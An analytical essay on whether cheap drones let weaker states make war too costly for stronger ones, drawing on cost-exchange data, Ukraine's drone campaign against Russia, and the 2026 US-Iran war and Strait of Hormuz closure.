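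In 2026 an Iranian missile destroyed an E-3 early-warning aircraft worth about $300 million. If a $4 million Patriot always hit its target, firing one to protect such an aircraft would be worth the cost whenever the incoming weapon had more than a 1.3 percent chance of hitting it. Firing one to protect a $100,000 truck would never be worth the cost unless there were people inside.

Saving money on defense can be risky. CSIS gives the example of the USS *Gravely*, a destroyer that shot down a Houthi anti-ship missile with its rapid-firing gun. The shells were probably cheaper than the missile, but the missile came within a mile of a $2 billion ship and its crew. Ships also have to carry interceptors for the worst threat they might meet, so a captain may have only an expensive missile to fire at a cheap drone.

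*Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, from JAPCC, a NATO-linked centre on air power, makes a similar case for the Red Sea, where it puts the cost ratio between 2:1 and 100:1 against the defenders. This paper and the CSIS one come from people who work on air defence and have a professional interest in its reputation. Their argument still holds for a single engagement, but it is weaker for a long war, as CSIS accepts, because interceptors give the defender time to end the threat by other means. If no other means works, the defender has to keep paying for interceptors.

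Voters see the prices of weapons more easily than the value of what air defence protects. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, who compared American air defence against Iran to "throwing Ferraris at Frisbees" and refused to support more money for the Pentagon until it had a new strategy. The newsletter calls this way of thinking misguided, but a misleading cost ratio can still create the political pressure that Mack described.

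### When does a cheap weapon favour the poorer side?

A rich country can buy cheap weapons too, so a low price alone gives the poorer side no advantage. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?* lists questions to settle before predicting which side autonomous weapons will help, and four of them apply directly to cheap drones.

The answer depends partly on whether extra spending brings diminishing returns. A small nuclear arsenal deters almost as well as a large one, so a poor nuclear power gets much of the benefit for a fraction of the money. If a weapon's military value grew with the square root of spending, a country that spent 100 times as much would get only ten times the value. Interceptors do not have diminishing returns, since 100 of them stop roughly 100 times as many drones as one does. Attacks on shipping might, because a few hits can frighten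 away most captains.

One side's targets may also be easier for drones to identify than the other's. Software recognises a tank or a power station more easily than a guerrilla in ordinary clothes, so armed drones help insurgents more than they help a weaker state such as Iran, which has tanks and power stations of its own. Surveillance drones may cancel that advantage.

States can get parts more easily than insurgents can. According to the Georgetown article, it is doubtful that insurgents could make thousands of good drones a day, though their record with roadside bombs suggests that they could make or smuggle some. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine runs its targeting software on small Nvidia computers about 14 times less powerful than the company's H200 data-centre chip. Export controls on the most advanced chips therefore do little to stop a weaker state from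 running such software.

Rich countries have found it hard to make cheap weapons in large numbers. Scharre reports that Ukraine produces four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000, although the American economy is 140 times larger. Replicator, a Pentagon programme begun in 2023, aimed to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems quickly but delivered only hundreds. The United States also avoids drones made in China, which dominates the market, and pays much more for American ones. Scharre thinks the country could catch up if it made drones a priority, as it did with armoured vehicles in 2007, when it fielded 10,000 in about 18 months.

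The remaining question, who has access to countermeasures, may be the most important. If stopping swarms required large laser weapons or similar systems, only states could own such defenses. If no countermeasure worked well, foreign armies might have to stay away.

The torpedo boat is a precedent for the cheap drone. In the late nineteenth century, French naval thinkers known as the Jeune École ("young school") argued that small, fast, cheap torpedo boats would end the dominance of large warships, and with it that of Britain's navy. Navies responded with nets, stronger hulls, quick-firing guns and a new kind of small, fast ship, the destroyer. Britain kept its large ships. Submarines later revived the threat by hiding instead of relying on speed and numbers, but the Allies eventually developed countermeasures to them too. Interceptor drones resemble destroyers because they use the attacker's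 own idea against him. But a fleet that needs destroyers to protect its battleships costs more than one that does not, so even a failed challenge can be expensive for the stronger side.

### The case against a drone revolution

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) rejects three common claims: that drones slip through air defences and so favour the attacker, that their low cost makes weak and strong armies more equal, and that they make close combat unnecessary.

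Their theory starts in the 1960s, when better sensors and guided missiles made air warfare much deadlier. They quote the American general William DePuy: "what we see we can hit; what we hit we can kill." Aircraft and air defences have since competed to find each other without being found. A defender has to switch on a radar to search the sky, but the radar's signal reveals its position. An attacker tries to avoid detection by flying low, jamming radars and sending decoys. Both need advanced equipment, support from other units and highly trained people. On this view, drones are part of the same competition, and a force that buys them still needs all of these things.

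Calcara and colleagues tested the theory on the wars that enthusiasts most often cite: the 2019–20 campaign in western Libya, the Syrian civil war and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. They concluded that drones were vulnerable to air defences and jamming, needed expensive support, and could not replace ground troops as long as the enemy could hide. They also drew the practical lesson that a great power could rebalance a war in which drones were doing well by sending its ally air defences, jammers and skilled operators.

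The study covers only drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms and stay in the air for long periods. A Shahed weighs about a third of that, and an FPV drone far less. The article acknowledges this limit, though its title suggests a broader conclusion.

### What 2025 and 2026 add

Recent wars have shown that large drones are vulnerable, as sceptics argued. In *Are Expensive Drones Numbered?*, Miller (2026) counts more than 70 American Predators and Reapers lost to the Houthis and Iran, worth over $1 billion. The US lost seven Reapers, worth more than $200 million, in six weeks of operations against the Houthis in 2025, and at least 45 more in the war on Iran by mid-August 2026. The manufacturer, General Atomics, said that fewer than ten new Reapers were available for sale worldwide. Ukraine also lost 26 of its Turkish Bayraktar TB2s, which cost about $5 million each, and had stopped flying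 them by the summer of 2022.

The Houthis and Iran had limited air defences, yet they destroyed aircraft that cost the United States about $30 million each. The United States could afford them but could not replace them quickly. These losses do not support the sceptics' view that military inequalities will persist.

Cheap drones fit the theory less well because their users expect to lose most of them. The CSIS study of Russia's strikes estimates that Shahed-type drones cost about $350,000 per target hit, compared with about $1 million for Russia's most cost-effective missile. At $35,000 a drone, roughly one in ten gets through. Miller reports that both sides in Ukraine launch 16,000 to 17,000 small handheld drones a day and that 80 to 90 percent fail. An army with a fleet of Reapers could not sustain losses at that rate for a week. A Shahed also needs no pilot and no live link to a base,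 so its user can do without much of the support that Calcara and colleagues thought essential.

Some sceptics argue that Ukraine is a special case. Justin Bronk, a British air power specialist, writes in Foreign Affairs that short-range drones work so well there because neither side controls the air. The war with Iran was a partial test of that argument. The United States dominated the sky over Iran, but Iran kept launching long-range drones. However, Iranian missiles destroyed the most valuable American aircraft lost on the ground. Drones seem to have contributed more by using up interceptors and threatening ships than by destroying major weapons.

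The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites another objection, that drones cannot take or hold territory. This is a serious problem for an occupier but much less so for a state that only needs to survive. *The drone revolution?*, an academic reply to both enthusiasts and sceptics, criticises the division of analysts into those two camps as too rigid. The evidence from 2026 supports that criticism, since whether cheap drones make war too expensive for the stronger side depends on the drones' size and what their owner is trying to achieve.

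### The first results of cheap interceptors

The stronger side has started to copy the weaker side's methods. The US Army deployed Merops interceptor drones to the Middle East in March 2026. In July, Business Insider reported that American forces had used Merops successfully in combat for the first time, against a Shahed over Kuwait. Ukrainian crews had already used it to destroy more than 1,000 Shahed-type drones. *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Merops took 142 days to become an established army programme, which is very fast by Pentagon standards.

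Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, says the United States has "flipped the cost curve". At Scharre's prices, he is right if each Shahed costs $35,000 and wrong if it costs $7,000, though even then the defender's disadvantage is small. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* agrees with him about cheap drones but warns against buying all air defences this way, because reliability matters more than price when a single failure could be disastrous. In the month of the success in Kuwait, Iranian attacks killed at least four American service members and wounded almost a hundred.

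Cheap interceptors also have to fly reliably, and they need supporting equipment. A manager at Dignitas, a Ukrainian charity that trains interceptor crews, told the news site LB.ua in September that many companies had rushed into the business and some of their drones could not fly properly. The $15,000 price of a Merops interceptor does not cover the system's radar, launcher or ground station. FPRI's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025) argues that the larger task is to share data so that any sensor can guide any weapon. Rich countries should be better at that than insurgents, who can buy an interceptor drone more easily than a radar network.

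Weaker states can join in, however, and Ukraine now supplies interceptors to richer ones. BISI's *The Shahed model* puts the price of Ukrainian interceptors at $800 to $3,000 and reports that in March 2026 Ukraine signed ten-year defence agreements with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates to export them. This resembles the remedy that Calcara and colleagues proposed, except that the help came from a country fighting for its own survival. *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price is everything* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that by May, when NATO countries were comparing models, rival producers' prices differed by thousands of dollars instead of millions.

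Russia has adapted to cheap interceptors by sending jet-powered versions of the Geran, which are harder for a small propeller-driven drone to catch. *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that stopping one costs from $2,000 with an interceptor drone to $4 million with a missile, though the charity behind the estimate raises money for drones. President Zelenskyy announced in September that a new Ukrainian interceptor had succeeded against the jet-powered model, according to Defense Express' *Ukraine's New Interceptor Drone Successfully Used Against russian Jet-Powered Shaheds*. Jet engines presumably make each drone more expensive, so cheap interceptors are also raising the attacker's costs.

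## What has Ukraine shown about a weaker state facing a stronger army?

Ukraine has shown that a weaker state can hold off a much larger army for nearly five years. Drones have helped it hold ground far more than retake it. Russia also has millions of drones, so the war also tests what happens when the stronger side copies the weaker side's best weapon.

### How much stronger Russia was

Russia was about 7.5 times as powerful as Ukraine when it launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, according to Arreguín-Toft's formula, which multiplies population by troops and halves the stronger side's total. The 2022 population figures come from the World Bank, and the active troop figures come from *The Military Balance 2022*, the yearbook of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. The 2025 figures combine a United Nations population estimate for Ukraine, President Zelenskyy's figure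 for his army and the strength that Vladimir Putin authorised for Russia's.

| | Russia, early 2022 | Ukraine, early 2022 | Russia, early 2025 | Ukraine, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 144 million | 44 million | 144 million | 38 million |
| Troops | 900,000 | 196,600 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Population × troops (Russia's halved) | 64.8 trillion | 8.6 trillion | 108 trillion | 33.4 trillion |
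| Power ratio | 7.5 | 1 | 3.2 | 1 |

Russia easily passed the 5:1 threshold in 2022. Ukraine chose direct defence, using its regular army to stop the invaders from taking its cities. When both sides fight directly, Arreguín-Toft expects the stronger one to win "quickly and decisively". Many Western officials also thought Kyiv might fall within days, and some prepared to support a guerrilla war afterwards. The war has instead lasted more than four and a half years, close to the average length of wars in which the two sides take opposite approaches, which he expects the weaker side to win.

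His theory can be defended in two ways. He excluded wars in which the balance of forces moved dramatically towards equality, and Ukraine's mobilisation had narrowed Russia's advantage to about 3:1 by 2025. Russia's bombing of power stations and heating plants may also count as barbarism, which he expects to fail against a direct defence. He was unsure how to classify attacks on infrastructure, because the attacker does not aim at civilians but knows that some will die. The hardest fact for his theory to explain is that Ukraine beat back the assault on Kyiv in spring 2022, before most of its new soldiers had trained.

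### What Ukraine's drones have done

Ukraine's drone output has grown very quickly. Its defence ministry had supplied the army with about 1.2 million drones by 2024, according to *Ten Lessons from the Russia-Ukraine War* (Schori Liang, 2025), and Scharre's figure of four million a year came only two years later. *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (РБК-Україна) estimates 2026 output at eight to nine million FPV drones alone. That is a single estimate, but it fits the official trend. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the state procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, an increase of about 270 percent, not the 370 percent in the headline.

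Drones now cause most Russian casualties, as artillery once did, according to Scharre. Roman Kostenko, the secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told the *New York Times* in 2025 that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties in both armies. Outsiders cannot check such figures closely, and some deaths may have more than one cause, as when a drone wounds a soldier who is then killed by shellfire while waiting for rescue. But both sides' infantry now behave as if drones were the main danger.

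Claims about the number of hits need more caution. *Ukraine Now Has 1.5-to-1 Advantage Over Russia in FPV Drones* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in June that his forces had struck nearly 180,000 verified targets in May. Miller's figures of up to 17,000 small drones a day, with 80 to 90 percent failing, would allow at most about 105,000 hits a month, even if Ukraine had launched all of them. The Ukrainian total must therefore include artillery, reusable bomber drones or several hits on the same target, unless it is too high.

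Ukraine had almost no navy left after the first weeks of the invasion. Two years later it had sunk 13 Russian ships and damaged dozens more with explosive drone boats and anti-ship missiles, by Scharre's count. Schori Liang cites news reports of at least 20 medium or large vessels. The counts probably differ because of their dates and which ships they treat as sunk. A drone boat costs about $300,000. The *Ivanovets*, a ship that Ukraine reportedly sank with drone boats, was worth $70 million, so ten boats would have cost less than a twentieth as much.

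Russia moved most of its larger ships from Crimea to Novorossiysk, farther east, and in August 2023 Ukraine reopened its ports to merchant ships without Russia's consent. This is the clearest case of cheap unmanned weapons limiting what a stronger force could do. Missiles fired from the shore also weakened the fleet, sinking its flagship, the *Moskva*, in April 2022, and Turkey closed the straits to warships, so Russia could not bring in replacements from its other fleets. Ukraine still does not control the sea, because Russia can hit Ukrainian ports from the air.

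On land, Ukraine has struck deep inside Russia. In the last week of November, its drones hit oil facilities in Bashkortostan and Tatarstan, more than 1,100 kilometres from the border, and Putin acknowledged the rising economic cost, according to *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, a newsletter by the analyst Ivan Torres (Jomini of the West, 2026). Refineries have been a main target. *Ukraine Update* (Hill, 2026) describes Russia importing 400,000 barrels of fuel a day, with more rationing and widespread shortages in the Caucasus.

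A pause in the autumn shows how much the campaign depends on repeated attacks. President Trump asked Ukraine to stop attacking refineries on 13 September and again on 10 October. Ukraine paused after an attack on 15 October, and Russian repairs raised fuel production. When the attacks resumed on 30 October, production fell at its fastest rate of the year. Hill argues that Ukraine can win this way. Whether or not he is right, cheap drones can damage refineries faster than Russia can repair them, as long as the attacks continue. An ally's objections may also limit a weaker state's use of its best weapon.

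Mack assumed that insurgents could not attack the stronger side's territory, so he did not need to consider whether such attacks would shorten a war. Ukraine can attack Russian territory, and so far the Russian government has promised retaliation. Putin has signed a three-year budget that keeps defence at about a third of federal spending.

### The cycle of jamming and counter-jamming

An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands and one carrying the video. A jammer drowns them out by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Changing frequency helps until the enemy jams the new one too. Replacing the radio link with a fibre-optic cable prevents jamming and removes the emissions that let the enemy detect the drone or trace its pilot. But the drone has to carry kilometres of cable, which can tangle. Shortages have also made the cable expensive, according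 to the Carnegie AI Safety blog article *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"*. The next solution is terminal guidance, which needs neither a cable nor a signal near the target.

Each answer to jamming leaves the enemy something else to attack. Terminal guidance does not help a pilot who loses the link before finding a target, and fibre-optic cable does not protect the pilots themselves, whom both armies now hunt. Plain radio drones also remain in use because they are still the cheapest way to hit a target where the front has no jammers.

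Russia often led this cycle, so the usual picture of a small, inventive army facing a large, slow one is only partly right. The dates below are approximate because both armies tried most of these things in small numbers first.

| Step | Who did it first on a large scale | When the other side followed |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range one-way attack drones | Russia, autumn 2022, with Iranian Shaheds | Ukraine, 2024 |
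| FPV drones | Ukraine, 2023 | Russia, within a year |
| Fibre-optic control | Russia, 2024 | Ukraine, about a year later |
| A separate drone branch of the armed forces | Ukraine, June 2024 | Russia, November 2025 |
| Explosive drone boats | Ukraine, from October 2022 | Russia, first known sinking in August 2025 |

Copying took about a year for the weapons that mattered most at the front, but nearly three years at sea, where Russia had few Ukrainian ships to attack. Neither side clearly leads in terminal guidance. Both use it, and the drone that picked its own target in Zaporizhzhia in July was Russian.

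Russia has out-produced Ukraine in some kinds of drone, but apparently not in FPV drones, the most common kind. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia planned to make about two million FPV drones that year, half the four million drones of all types that Ukraine makes by Scharre's figure. In June 2026, Syrskyi claimed that Ukraine had a 1.5 to 1 advantage in FPV drones. If that ratio and the estimate of eight to nine million a year for Ukraine are both right, Russia too has expanded, and is making or buying five to six million a year, more than double its reported plan for 2025.

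Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's order for long-range drones in 2026 exceeds 100,000, and calls it a bet on exhausting Ukraine's air defences (Katola, 2026, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*). In 2025, it expected about 30,000 long-range drones and a similar number of decoys. Syrskyi said in January that Russia planned to reach 1,000 drones a day (Литвин, 2026, *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу*). Actual launches are well below that. Russia fired 917 one-way attack drones in the last week of November, its lowest total in 14 weeks, but even that pace amounts to nearly 48,000 a year.

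Russia is also improving its drones. Syrskyi expected it to raise the jet-powered share of its drone strikes to 50 percent, according to *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026), which puts the speed of the jet-powered drones at 500 kilometres an hour. Torres found that both the jet-powered share and the share getting through rose in late November. Zelenskyy says Russia plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions, which circle before attacking. *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026) traces the figure to internal Russian documents that Ukrainian intelligence obtained. That sum would buy about 340,000 drones at $35,000 each, though faster ones presumably cost more.

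All these forecasts come from Ukrainian officials, who have reason to stress the threat because they want air defence from their allies. Russian sources sometimes suggest a smaller threat. In early December a pro-war Russian blogger complained that the shortage of attack drones at the front was as bad as the shell shortage of 2023–24, the news site Charter 97 reports. The blogger said that manufacturers had drones ready, but that purchases had stopped after an order cut suppliers' maximum profit from 12 percent to 1 percent. One blogger's complaint is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, a larger industry does not guarantee more drones where soldiers need them.

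### The war in early December 2026

The front has almost stopped moving. The news agency AFP analysed data from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, and found that Russia had gained an average of about 10.5 square kilometres a month since May, compared with hundreds a month in 2024 and 2025. Russia holds about 19 percent of Ukraine (ta3, *Moskva hlási len minimálne územné zisky*, 2026).

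Russia has probably lost ground overall this autumn. In October it took about 140 square kilometres and lost about 167, according to ISW figures published by Radio Svoboda. Counts for November disagree. AFP credits Russia with a gain of just under 20 square kilometres, while Костенко (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, reports that Ukraine regained 88 and that Russia suffered a net loss for the fourth month of the year. Much of the disagreement may arise because it is hard to locate a front line held by a few scattered soldiers. Torres also found that Russia lost ground for six weeks in a row in the Donbas, the eastern region it most wants. But Ukraine took nothing in the last of those weeks, and the ground has begun to freeze, making it easier for vehicles to move.

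Ukraine's General Staff counted 54,400 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in October, the most in any month of the war, according to Cole (2026), in *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*. That is nearly 390 casualties for each square kilometre captured, without subtracting the land Russia lost. Armies have an incentive to overcount enemy losses, and Ukraine rarely publishes its own. But Russia also seems to be losing soldiers faster than it recruits them, and ISW thinks this is probably why Putin has turned increasingly to ballistic missiles and jet-powered drones.

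Russia has the upper hand in the air. On 7 November it fired 36 ballistic missiles, and Ukraine intercepted four, according to Ynet, an Israeli news site. A few days earlier, Russian glide bombs killed 72 people at an educational complex in the Zaporizhzhia region that had become an aid centre. The dead included rescuers hit by a second strike. Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones cannot counter either weapon. Russia's attacks resemble Gartzke's prediction that a side unable to win against machines at the front will attack the people behind them, except that Russia is the stronger side.

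Negotiations have produced little. Russian and Ukrainian delegations met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, for the first time since February, and agreed in principle to exchange 1,000 prisoners each. Russia still demands that Ukraine leave the parts of the Donbas that Russian troops have failed to take (Cole, 2026, *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted*). Russian negotiators said they had no mandate even to discuss a halt to strikes on the power grid or calm in the Black Sea (Dixon and Beznosiuk, 2026, *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027*).

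Zelenskyy says that Ukraine would accept a ceasefire along the current front without recognising Russia's annexations. *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) names Russia's territorial demands and its opposition to European security forces as the main obstacles. American, European and Ukrainian officials met online on 4 December to prepare for another round of talks, but *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that nobody had set a date.

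### How much of this is due to drones?

Drones contributed little to Ukraine's survival in 2022, but they explain much of the stalemate in 2026. The course of the war helps separate their effect from that of other causes.

| Period | What happened | Part played by drones | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2022 | Russia fails to take Kyiv | Small, mostly spotting for artillery | Poor Russian planning, Ukrainian artillery, volunteers |
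| Autumn 2022 | Ukraine retakes much of Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson | Spotting for artillery | Western rockets, too few Russian infantry |
| Summer 2023 | Ukraine's counter-offensive fails | Help the Russian defenders too | Russian minefields and trenches |
| 2024–25 | Russia advances slowly | Make each advance much more expensive | Ukraine's shortage of soldiers and shells, Russian glide bombs |
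| 2026 | The front almost stops | Cause most casualties, hit supplies behind the front | European money, Russian recruitment problems |

Russian errors mattered most at the beginning of the invasion. Russia attacked along several routes at once with fewer than 200,000 troops, apparently expecting the government to collapse, and its columns ran short of fuel on the roads to Kyiv. Its goals have remained too ambitious. Giorgi Revishvili, a military analyst whom Cole quotes, points out that Russia still aimed to take the whole Donbas by the end of 2026.

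Mobilisation gave Ukraine an army more than four times the size of the one it started with. In June 2026 Syrskyi put the Russian force in Ukraine at 721,300, РБК-Україна reports. Zelenskyy had claimed 880,000 troops for Ukraine, but that total includes many who never go near the front. Russia has committed roughly half of its authorised strength, the share that Arreguín-Toft's formula assumes. Fortifications help whichever army is defending. Minefields stopped Ukraine's Western tanks in 2023, and a chain of fortified cities in the Donetsk region, which Ukraine has been strengthening since 2014, has since slowed Russia's advance.

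Western aid is the hardest cause to separate from the drones themselves, because it pays for many of them. Two reductions in US aid provide a rough test. When Congress held up military aid from late 2023 to April 2024, Ukraine ran short of shells. FPV drones made up for some of them, but Ukraine still lost Avdiivka. In 2025 the United States almost stopped donating weapons, yet by 2026 the front was holding better than before. By then Ukraine was making several times as many drones, and European governments had taken over much of the cost. Drones therefore seem able to replace much of the foreign artillery, but they cannot replace foreign money or Patriot missiles. Ukraine's 2027 budget depends on a loan that the European Union has not yet approved.

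Ukraine also relies on foreign surveillance technology that it could not have built itself. Front-line units send drone video through the American company SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, which Fedorov has called "the blood of our entire communications infrastructure". Ukrainian analysts use Palantir software to search commercial satellite images. Schori Liang writes that Ukraine has used AI and battle-management software to cut the time between detecting a target and destroying it to about 30 seconds.

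A private company's decisions can therefore affect the front. Russian troops had also been using Starlink terminals without authorisation until SpaceX blocked them in February 2026, and Revishvili counts February among the months when Ukraine gained ground. Other things changed that month, so this is at best weak evidence that the block helped Ukraine. The episode is still a warning to other weaker states, because few could expect the same help as Ukraine, and a supplier could cut them off as SpaceX did the Russian troops.

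### Why holding has been easier than advancing

Autonomy in the strict sense has contributed modestly so far. Human pilots fly most drones on both sides, and terminal guidance mainly helps more of them hit their targets where jamming is heavy. Unmanned weapons in general have done much more, mostly for the defender. A drone crew several kilometres back can watch the open ground that attackers have to cross and hit them before they reach a trench. Russia used to attack in groups of 30 to 50 people. Its soldiers now more often advance in ones and twos and gather in a cellar or a ruined house behind the first Ukrainian positions. РБК-Україна attributes the change to the large number of drones.

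Ukraine's shortage of soldiers matters because small groups can get through a thinly held line, drones see poorly in fog, and soldiers eventually have to clear cellars. Ukraine lowered the minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 in 2024 and is still short of infantry. Drones reduce the number of people it needs, but not to zero. Kasapoğlu (2026) argues in *The Rise Of Machine-Speed Adaptive Hyperwar In Ukraine’s Drone Campaign* that drones let small units achieve far more than their numbers suggest, and that Ukraine's drone commanders increasingly treat drones as a way of generating forces.

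Advancing takes more people than holding, and Russian drones make advancing as dangerous for Ukrainians as Ukrainian drones make it for Russians. Ukraine's successes in 2026 came after long preparation. An operation that began in late May north of Lyman stopped Russia from surrounding the fortified cities. Revishvili attributes much of the year's improvement to strikes on depots, headquarters and drone crews behind the Russian front. This fits Kasapoğlu's argument that an army now has to wear down the enemy's sensors, jammers and supplies before it can move.

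The *New York Times* reported in December that two Ukrainian assault regiments were developing a method called Phalanx, in which tanks draw fire and give cover while infantry advance and drones support both. Germany has provided $430 million for units that use it, according to a summary by the Russian site RuNews24, but the vulnerability of tanks and a shortage of soldiers limit what the method can achieve. At a rate of 88 square kilometres a month, Ukraine would need more than a century to recover the rest of its territory.

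Russia has more people than Ukraine but loses soldiers much faster. It could order another mobilisation like that of September 2022, which called up 300,000 men and drove many others to leave the country. At October's rate of losses, a call-up of that size would replace less than six months' casualties.

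## Could Iran and the Houthis make a superpower pay?

Iran and the Houthis have both inflicted losses on the United States for attacking them, although neither could keep American aircraft out of its skies. The Houthis endured seven weeks of bombing in 2025 and then obtained a truce that left them free to attack other countries' ships. Iran has survived a far larger war since February 2026 but has not managed to end it. Both have a coast beside a narrow strait that much of the world's trade passes through, an advantage few weaker sides share.

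### What Iran and the United States wanted

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, during negotiations over its nuclear programme. They had bombed its nuclear sites the previous June, and over the winter Iran's government had killed thousands of protesters. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026), President Trump's goals were to destroy Iran's ballistic missiles and navy, prevent it from ever acquiring a nuclear weapon and end its support for armed groups abroad. He also urged Iranians to take over their government.

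Iran's leaders mainly wanted to stay in power. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) concludes that they probably see the war as a threat to the regime's existence. They have also demanded an end to sanctions, protection against further attacks and a say over who uses the Strait of Hormuz. This is close to the imbalance of interests Mack described.

### From the first strikes to the blockade

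The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with Maven helping to sort the intelligence, and the speed seems to have helped. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* estimates that Iranian missile and drone attacks fell by 80 to 90 percent after about five days. By then the attackers had also suppressed Iran's air defences, so their aircraft could drop guided bombs costing about $100,000 in place of $2.6 million Tomahawk missiles. Software was only one reason for this success, since Israel had already bombed Iranian air defences in 2024.

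Iran fired back at Israel, at American bases in five countries and at the Gulf states' airports and energy facilities. Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the United States and its partners had intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026). Scharre counted only 4,400 Iranian drones launched in the first 39 days, so Cooper's total may include later attacks or drones from Iran's allies.

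CSIS estimates that about a tenth of Iran's weapons got through. Those that did were accurate. The *Washington Post* identified 228 damaged structures on American bases, but in June CSIS found little evidence that the damage had restricted American operations. The naval base in Bahrain seems to be an exception. Iran reportedly destroyed much of it, and the US Navy had to reroute supplies through Diego Garcia, an island more than 2,000 miles to the south.

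Iran's most effective reply was to close the Strait of Hormuz. About a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade passed through it in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Threats and a few attacks on ships stopped nearly all traffic within days. Brookings' *From chokepoint to crisis* (2026) calls the result the largest disruption in the history of the oil market. It also explains that the United States was affected despite being the world's largest producer, because oil trades globally and Americans pay the world price.

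| Date in 2026 | State of the war | Price of a barrel of Brent crude |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | The day before the attack | $72 |
| 31 March | Heavy fighting, strait almost closed | $118 |
| 8 April | Ceasefire begins | $95 |
| 29 April | Ceasefire holds, US blockade in force | $118 |
| 1 July | Two weeks after a peace memorandum | $72 |
| 10 September | Strikes resume | $108 |

The two sides agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 7 April, with Pakistan mediating, but Iran soon halted shipping again in response to Israeli attacks in Lebanon. On 13 April the United States began blockading Iran's ports. In May it started an operation to bring stranded ships out of the Gulf, then paused it after two days, reportedly because Saudi Arabia would not let American forces use its territory or airspace.

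Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum in June to end the war. The United States would lift its blockade and let Iran sell oil, Iran would let ships pass without charge for 60 days, and the two would use that time to negotiate a final deal on sanctions and the nuclear programme. The agreement failed over the strait. Iran read it as confirming its right to control the traffic, and when tankers began using a route close to Oman, Iran attacked them. American strikes followed, and on 8 July Trump declared the memorandum "over". The blockade resumed six days later.

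Since then the war has alternated between exchanges of strikes and pauses. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) lists six tanker incidents in the region between 4 and 6 December, at least five of them attacks. An American F-16 also went down over the strait on 4 December, apparently because another American aircraft fired on it, and an unmanned boat rescued the pilot. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the next day that Iran was still offering to reopen the strait and stop fighting.

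Estimates of how much traffic gets through are disputed. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) quotes an Iranian naval commander who said five or six ships a day were passing, down from more than 3,600 a month (about 120 a day) before the war. The Joint Maritime Information Center's *Update 112 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026), an official warning to shipping, gives an American figure of about 30 assisted crossings a day in early November, while independent trackers saw far fewer. Some ships may switch off the transponders that trackers rely on. Even 30 a day is only a quarter of the prewar rate.

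### What the United States has lost

By mid-September the Iran war had killed 18 American service members and wounded 824. Clinton pulled out of Somalia because the same number died in one battle, but these deaths were spread over more than six months, and six came in the crash of one refuelling aircraft.

Most of the aircraft losses caused no deaths. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 aircraft lost or damaged by early October, including 49 drones. Of these drones, 45 were Reapers, about a quarter of the American fleet. Iranian fire apparently brought down only three crewed aircraft in flight. Friendly fire destroyed three others, and American forces deliberately destroyed six more during rescue missions. Iran did more harm to aircraft and equipment on the ground, including a radar for THAAD, the American system that intercepts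 ballistic missiles at high altitude. Axios' *Iran war costs grow as key U.S. systems are knocked out* (2026) cites early cost estimates that include replacing a radar at a base in Qatar.

Interceptors may be the most serious loss. The Pentagon keeps the numbers secret, and outside estimates differ. Stars and Stripes (2026) published a CSIS count from July, and Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026) reports one from CNN.

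| Estimate | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, July | About two-thirds used, 759–827 left | 38–48% used, 234–278 left of 452 |
| US officials quoted in the press, August | About 1,700 fired | About 200 fired |
| CNN, August | Half used | Nearly 80% used |

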